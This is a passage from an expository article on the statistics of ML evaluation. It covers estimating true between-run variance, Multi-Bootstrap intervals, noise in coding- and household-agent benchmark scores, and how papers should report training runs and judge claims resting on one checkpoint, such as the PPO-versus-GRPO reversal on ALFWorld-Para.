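To estimate the true variance between runs, Jordan used the results on individual items. Let $x_{ri}$ be 1 if the model from run $r$ gets item $i$ right and 0 if it does not, and let $\bar{x}_r$ be that model's score on all $n$ items. The estimate is

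$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}_r(\bar{x}_r)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}_r(x_{ri})\right)$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_r$ means the variance across runs. The sum gives the variance that the scores would have if a model's success on one item were unrelated to its success on any other. Better and worse models produce extra variance, because a better model tends to succeed on many items at once.

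The models' errors on two of the CIFAR-10 photographs appeared unrelated. The models classified one photograph correctly in 36.2% of runs and the other in 60.7%. If the errors were independent, a model would get both right in 22.0% of runs, close to the actual 21.8%. Over the whole test set, the models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.033 points. Most of the apparent differences between models came from the limited number of test photographs.

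This was not true of models with less training. Among models trained for only four passes over the data, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points and the true one was 0.52.

Results for fine-tuned language models were mixed. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task in which the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Model | Standard deviation of test scores | Estimated true standard deviation |
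|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The measured spreads for BERT-base and BERT-large differ by a factor of less than three, but the true spreads differ by a factor of ten. Choosing the BERT-base run with the best score would mostly mean choosing a lucky one, whereas the best BERT-large runs really were better.

Unfamiliar material also increased the true variance. Among 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test and 0.257 on sketches. McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies showed a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Jordan did not find the cause, but the variance between runs can evidently increase many times over on unfamiliar material and still be small.

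For the five household agents, the estimator would give between 16.5 and 16.9 points, regardless of which tasks each agent failed. But the estimator assumes that the test items are independent draws. If 40 paraphrases all replace "book" with "novel", an agent that doesn't connect the two words fails most of them, and the estimator counts this as a broad difference in ability. A team can reduce the problem by treating items that share a substitute name as one group.

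### Resampling runs and items together

A confidence interval for a recipe's average should account for uncertainty from both the choice of runs and the choice of test items. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap for this. Like any bootstrap, it resamples the collected data with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all.

For the household agents, a program would draw five agents, allowing repeats (for instance, agents 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5). It would then draw 200 tasks from the 200 paraphrased ones, also allowing repeats, and average the selected agents' results on those tasks. After 1,000 such rounds, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. Every agent in a round gets the same selection of tasks, so an easy or hard selection still moves all the scores together.

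The method can also compare two recipes. If each run of one recipe is paired with a run of the other that started from the same pretrained model, the program draws the two runs together. Otherwise it draws each recipe's runs separately but still uses the same tasks for both. When each pretrained model has several fine-tuned copies, the program draws pretrained models and averages over all the copies of each.

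Sellam and colleagues showed that a bootstrap can overstate the evidence for a difference when it resamples only the models or only the test items. They compared two ways of weakening BERT's association between pronouns and occupations, with 25 models for each and a test covering 60 occupations. The second method appeared to leave less bias. Resampling only the models gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.13, so the data did not establish a difference.

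Five runs are too few for the Multi-Bootstrap to work well. Resampling only the five agents gives an interval of about 53% to 79% for the recipe's average, much narrower than the t-interval of 45% to 87%. The mathematical result behind the method applies when there are many runs and many items, and a bootstrap of five runs can only redraw the same five scores. With few runs, it is safer to use the t-interval and also allow for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

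### How noisy agents' scores are in practice

In the largest of the 2026 measurements, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same coding agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points across repeated runs, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. They collected 60,000 attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software, using three models in two programs at two temperatures each.

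Lowering the temperature to zero sometimes increased the noise, and it could also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview's average with nano-agent fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at zero. A team that lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore be measuring behaviour that its users will never see.

A larger test set does not always help either. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored each resulting program on a million flights. The scoring error was about 0.0005 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Scores from repeated attempts by the same agent typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the averages of the six combinations of agent and model. Each attempt produced a different program, and testing on more flights would only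 have made each program's score more precise.

Differences between training runs can be as small as evaluation noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested fixed models on competition mathematics with three evaluation seeds. The standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30, even though each score averaged 32 answers per problem. Three separate training runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which evaluation noise alone could explain.

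Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared differences between trained models with evaluation noise more directly in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*. They examined three reinforcement learning runs from OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project for training agents, that all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The runs' averages across the project's three main benchmarks differed by at most 1.6 points, and their averages across a group of other benchmarks differed by at most 2.0. When the researchers tested one of the three checkpoints twice, its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on a finance test with only 50 tasks.

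Scores from different runs varied by 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. Raoof and colleagues concluded that most of the variation on individual benchmarks was evaluation noise. The pattern fits that explanation, since noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows. But a single repeated test gives only a rough estimate of the noise.

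The three runs were also close but not exact repeats. The team exported the runs' checkpoints at different steps and describes one run as having a different learning rate, which controls the size of each update. However, the paper's list of settings gives that same rate for the main run, so it is unclear how much the runs differed. Such changes would usually increase the spread, so the close agreement is more reassuring. But because of them, the figures do not isolate the effect of chance within one fixed recipe.

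Runs with nearly equal averages in this study may also differ in which tests they do better on. Two of the runs averaged 21.7% and 21.2% on the main benchmarks. The first led by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, but trailed by 3.3 points on OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of similar tasks. The gap between the runs therefore changed by about 8 points from one benchmark to the other, with a standard error of about 3 based on the paper's standard errors. Noise alone would rarely produce a change that large in a comparison chosen beforehand, but this one stands out only after looking through all the results, so it would need confirmation from new runs.

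## Reporting the runs and judging claims that rest on one checkpoint

A paper about a training recipe should report scores for every model trained, on both the original and paraphrased wording. Readers can then calculate the between-run variance and see whether a few bad runs pulled the average down. Many papers give only an average or the score of one checkpoint, so readers have to judge how much of the result would hold if the model were retrained.

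### What to report

If researchers report only that their agents averaged 90% on the original wording and 66% on the paraphrases, readers can't tell whether every agent lost about 24 points or some lost 9 and others 46. A table with one row per training run, listing both scores and the paraphrase gap, would show which happened.

The rows should include runs that went badly. If training collapsed in one run, it may also collapse for others who follow the recipe, so that run's score belongs in the average. A run that stopped because a disk failed gives no information about the recipe, so researchers can leave it out of the average if they mention it. They should write the rule for exclusions before they see any scores, because it is easy to find a technical fault in a run that scored poorly.

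A paper that reports an average should also report an interval and define it. The average for the five household agents described earlier could correctly be reported as 66 ± 17 (standard deviation), 66 ± 8 (standard error) or 66 ± 21 (half the width of the 95% interval). Under a conference checklist reproduced in *LoopRPT* (2026), authors should define their error bars, name the source of variation that the bars capture, and avoid symmetric bars that extend beyond the possible range. Brittle runs easily produce such bars. If four agents score 90% and one scores 20%, the t-interval runs from 37% to 115%, so it is more useful to report the five scores.

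The worst score is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, the worst of three runs will on average be about 7 points below the recipe's average, the worst of five about 9 and the worst of ten about 12. A team that trains more agents will therefore tend to report a lower worst score for the same recipe.

Reports should state the checkpoint rule just as explicitly. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives every method 250 updates and uses the average over the last five scheduled tests as the main score. It averages within each training seed before calculating the spread across seeds. It also lists the score of every seed and states that the intervals include zero in all four settings with Qwen2.5 models.

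Reports should count training seeds and evaluation seeds separately. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives standard deviations for "evaluations over independent random seeds", with three or five seeds, but these could be either kind. *StraTA* (2026), which trains agents to write a short plan and then follow it, also averages over three seeds. These are probably repeated tests of one model, because the paper gives a ± figure even for untrained models, which have no training seed to vary, and some trained agents have a spread of exactly zero on a whole type of task.

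A write-up of the household agents could be as short as this:

> The six training runs used training seeds 1 to 6. The seed sets the adapter's starting weights and the data order, and the training tasks are the same in every run. Run 6 stopped at step 120 because of a disk failure and has no scores. All scores come from the last checkpoint, at step 1,000, as planned before training. Each scored agent attempted the same 200 original and 200 paraphrased episodes once, with one evaluation seed. Half of the paraphrases replace object names with synonyms, and half phrase the goal as a question.

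| Training seed | Original wording | Paraphrased version | Paraphrase gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| 2 | 91% | 74% | 17 points |
| 3 | 89% | 52% | 37 points |
| 4 | 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| 5 | 90% | 44% | 46 points |
| Average | 90% | 66% | 24 points |
| 95% interval over training runs | 89% to 91% | 45% to 87% | 3 to 45 points |
| Worst run | 89% | 44% | 46 points |

> The intervals do not cover the choice of test tasks or the effect of different training data.

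A full paper would add the scores for each kind of paraphrase.

### Comparing two recipes

Suppose five agents from a second recipe score 70%, 76%, 78%, 80% and 86% on the same paraphrased episodes. They average 78%, which is 12 points more than the first recipe's agents. If $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the two averages, $s_a$ and $s_b$ the standard deviations and $n_a$ and $n_b$ the numbers of runs, the 95% interval for the difference is

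$$(\bar{b}-\bar{a}) \pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_a^2}{n_a}+\frac{s_b^2}{n_b}}$$

The standard deviations are 16.9 and 5.8 points, so the square root is 8.0. Welch's method gives $t$ = 2.58, so the interval runs from about −9 to +33 points. The second recipe may be much better, but it could also be somewhat worse.

Someone who plans to train only one agent may care more about which recipe is more likely to produce the better one. Comparing each of the five agents from one recipe with each of the five from the other gives an estimate. The second recipe wins 17 of the 25 pairs, or 68%, which is below the 75% threshold that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend. If the recipes were identical, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would occur 42% of the time. With five runs each, one recipe has to win at least 23 pairs for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

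When there are few runs, it is weak evidence that every run of one recipe beat every run of the other. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two recipes for training small language models, with three training seeds each, and one recipe won all nine pairings of their runs. If the recipes were identical, one of them would still win all nine pairings in one experiment out of ten. The size of the difference is much stronger evidence, because the recipes' average pass rates were 4.2 to 5.0 points apart, while the run with one seed came within 0.15 points of the average of the other two.

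The share of pairs won does not show how large the wins are. In the household example, the first recipe's biggest win is by 11 points and the second's is by 42. The average depends on these margins, so it is the right summary for a team that will retrain many times and wants good results overall.

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. If four agents score 90% and one scores 20%, the interquartile mean is 90% and the ordinary mean is 76%. The interquartile mean suits comparisons across many tasks, but like the median, it can hide the brittle agents that a robustness study is meant to find.

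A team that will have to deploy whatever its next run produces should compare the worst run from each recipe, provided both recipes had the same number of runs. It can also set a minimum acceptable score in advance and count the runs below it. With a minimum of 60%, the first recipe has two failures in five runs and the second has none. This difference is too small to show that the second recipe fails less often, because if two failures were scattered at random among the ten runs, both would fall under the same recipe 44% of the time.

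Researchers should not compare recipes by the paraphrase gap alone, whichever summary they choose. An agent whose success rate falls from 50% to 45% when tasks are reworded has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90% to 75%, but it completes far fewer of the reworded tasks.

### Did PPO and GRPO really change places?

Results on ALFWorld-Para, a reworded household benchmark, show how much a ranking can depend on single checkpoints. Kim and colleagues found that their seven-billion-parameter PPO agent outscored the GRPO agent on the original wording (86.0% to 75.8%) but scored slightly lower on the paraphrases (49.8% to 50.9%). They concluded that the algorithms' ranking had reversed, although they had only one trained model of each, tested with three evaluation seeds.

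If both recipes have a between-run standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Two identical recipes will then differ by less than $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or about $2.8\,\sigma$, in 95% of such comparisons. A lead is therefore larger than run-to-run variance would usually produce only if $\sigma$ is less than the lead divided by 2.8.

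The GRPO agent leads the PPO agent by 1.1 points on the paraphrases. For two runs of the same recipe to differ by at least that much no more than 5% of the time, the run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.4 points or less. If $\sigma$ were 1 point, which would be unusually stable for an agent, they would differ by that much 44% of the time. Even if GRPO's true average were 1.1 points higher than PPO's, a new GRPO agent would beat a new PPO agent only 58% of the time if $\sigma$ were 4 points.

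The 10.2-point lead on the original wording is more solid, since $\sigma$ would have to be about 3.7 points for run-to-run variation to explain it. Published standard deviations for GRPO on ALFWorld fall on both sides of that value. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1.0 point for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports 3.6 points at that size and 5.2 points at 7 billion parameters. Both papers used three seeds, but it is unclear whether these were training seeds. Even if they were, three runs would give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

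Results from different research groups raise a further doubt. The table compares the two algorithms on the original wording.

| Source | Model size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* | 1.5 billion weights | 54.4% | 72.8% |
| *StraTA* | 1.5 billion weights | 85.5% | 75.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.5 billion weights | 56.5% | 73.4% |
| *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* | 7 billion weights | 80.4% | 77.6% |
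| *StraTA* | 7 billion weights | 87.4% | 79.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 86.0% | 75.8% |

Without any paraphrasing, GRPO leads PPO by 18 points at the smaller size in one source and trails it by 10 in another. Both sources use the same base models, but their code and some settings differ. For instance, GRPO made 8 attempts at each task in the GiGPO experiments and 32 in the StraTA experiments. Kim and colleagues trained their smaller PPO and GRPO agents with the GiGPO team's code and downloaded the larger ones from the StraTA team, and their scores follow the same division. The comparison is therefore between particular training recipes, which the names "PPO" and "GRPO" only partly describe.

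A narrower claim about the larger agents has more support. The PPO agent lost 36.2 points to paraphrasing and the GRPO agent 24.9, a difference of 11.3. This difference would stand out from noise only if the paraphrase gap had a between-run standard deviation below about 4 points. It may be that low, but nobody has measured it for these recipes. One of the small models that Aissi and colleagues trained varied far more than that on an unfamiliar prompt.

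Two more reversals in the same results are just as fragile. At 1.5 billion weights, the StraTA agent led the GiGPO agent by 7.2 points on the original wording but trailed it by 0.6 on the paraphrases. At seven billion, the GiGPO agent led by 3.7 points on the original wording but trailed by 0.7 on the paraphrases. At both sizes, the GiGPO and StraTA agents beat the PPO and GRPO agents on the paraphrases by at least 6.5 points. This pattern is better evidence about the recipes than any of the reversals because it recurs across separately trained models.

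The study's best-supported result is that all eight agents trained by reinforcement learning lost between 32% and 52% of their original success rates on the paraphrases. If the eight were a random sample of such agents, one could be 95% confident that at least 69% of similar training runs would lose more than a quarter of their success rate. They are not, so the 69% figure is only a guide, but the result does not depend on any single run.

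The untrained versions of the two base models also lost 37% and 45%, though from much lower scores, so this result does not show that reinforcement learning caused the loss. The size of the loss also varies by environment. On the reworded ScienceWorld tasks, four trained agents lost only 10% to 20%.

### How openly papers disclose single runs

Single training runs were common long before language agents. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) classified 85 computational linguistics articles from 2015 to 2021 by how they used seeds. He judged the use risky in 48, of which half relied on one fixed seed and half compared methods by varying only the seed. The other 37 used seeds to choose a model, combine several models or measure sensitivity to the seed. Risky uses did not become less common over the period.

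Bethard points out that his count of articles that used one fixed seed is probably too low, because his search found only articles containing the phrase "random seed". Researchers who never mention a seed have often used just one.

Bethard's other risky category, comparing methods by varying only the seed, is more debatable. He argues that this samples a small and biased part of what a method can produce, so a comparison should vary all the settings. He is right about claims about an algorithm in general, as the PPO results show. But varying only the seed is appropriate for a claim about one recipe with fixed settings, so some of those 24 articles may not have made a mistake.

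Researchers also can't solve the problem by agreeing on a good seed. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks to test a popular belief that seed 42 gives better results. They found that no seed was consistently best.

Some papers from 2026 are much more open. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) prevents the most likely misreading by stating that each training configuration ran once, with seed 42, and that its confidence intervals "do not describe variation across training runs".

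*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for correcting an imbalance that arises when agents are trained step by step. A long failed attempt produces more training examples than a short success, so it can influence the model more. One part of the method counts each attempt's outcome once, and the other gives every attempt equal total weight.

The paper states that each main result comes from one run with seed 0, and that resuming an interrupted run does not count as another seed. It reports no significance tests for these results and calls the differences purely descriptive. An appendix adds two training runs per method in two settings and lists every score.

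| Task and method | Main run | First extra run | Second extra run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain GRPO | 74.2% | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| ALFWorld, outcome correction only | 61.7% | 64.1% | 69.5% |
| ALFWorld, both corrections | 81.2% | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| WebShop, plain GRPO | 65.6% | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| WebShop, both corrections | 70.3% | 56.3% | 60.2% |

In the main ALFWorld runs, the outcome correction alone appears to lower performance by 12.5 points. It lowers performance by 7.0 points in the first extra run and has no effect in the second. The full method's lead grows from 7.0 points in the main runs to an average of 16.0 in the extra runs. Assuming equal spreads, the 95% interval for that average is about 10 to 22 points, so the extra runs provide real support for the full method on ALFWorld.

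Not all of these changes come from retraining. The researchers tested the main models at a temperature of 0.4 and the extra ones at zero, which may explain part of the 18-point drop for plain GRPO on WebShop. They also disclosed that they left out runs affected by bugs and all additional runs of two kinds, but they didn't give those scores, so readers can't check whether the excluded runs would have changed the averages.

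Papers should also disclose which baseline scores they copied from earlier work. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* copies its PPO score of 54.4% and reruns GRPO and two other algorithms itself. The paper labels the two groups and treats the copied scores only as reference points. PPO reached 85.5% in the StraTA experiments, so a reader who took 54.4% as what PPO can do would badly underestimate it.

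### When only one model matters

The main objection to repeated training is that a company deploys only one of the models that the recipe could have produced. For a decision about that model, the objection is correct. A company considering the first household agent needs enough test episodes with the kinds of wording its users will write. With 200 independent episodes, the agent's score of 81% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and training four more agents would not reduce that margin.

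Verma similarly accepts a single seed for a quantity averaged over many prompts, but not for a two-point gain from reinforcement learning or for a claim that a method is stable across runs. He also suggests that low variation within one trial can show that variation between seeds is small. This holds only if the seeds affect the test and not the training. Each of the five household agents would score almost the same in repeated tests, but their paraphrase scores range from 44% to 81%.

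The objection fails once the company retrains, whether for new tasks, a new base model or a bug fix, because the old score does not apply to the new weights. Even with the recipe that produced the 81% agent, the next agent could be like the two that scored 44% and 52%. The company may not notice unless it reruns the paraphrased test, because all five agents do equally well on the original wording.

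Testing an agent again takes little computing time compared with training it. Kim and colleagues needed 8 to 21 hours on a consumer GPU to run each agent trained by reinforcement learning through ALFWorld-Para once.

The objection also fails when someone credits the score to the method, because that amounts to a prediction about models that haven't been trained yet. Other teams may spend money based on that prediction. A company that chooses a recipe from published results relies on it, even if the company will deploy only one model.

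### Questions to ask about a single-checkpoint claim

- Is the claim about this model or about the recipe? For the model, check the number and variety of test episodes. For the recipe, count the training runs.
- What do the seeds vary? If untrained models also have a ± figure "over three seeds", those seeds are evaluation seeds.
- How large is the lead divided by 2.8? If models from this kind of recipe could plausibly have a larger between-run standard deviation than that, one run of each recipe cannot establish which is better.
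- Does the estimate of the spread come from paraphrases? A small spread on the original wording is not enough.
- When did the researchers choose the checkpoint, and had they already seen its score on the final paraphrases? If so, they need a fresh test.
- Did they train the competing methods themselves, with the same code and a similar budget? A copied score may come from a different recipe with the same name.
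- How many runs did they start, and what happened to the ones that are missing from the results?
- Do other separately trained models show the same effect? A large drop in eight agents is more convincing than a one-point difference between two of them.
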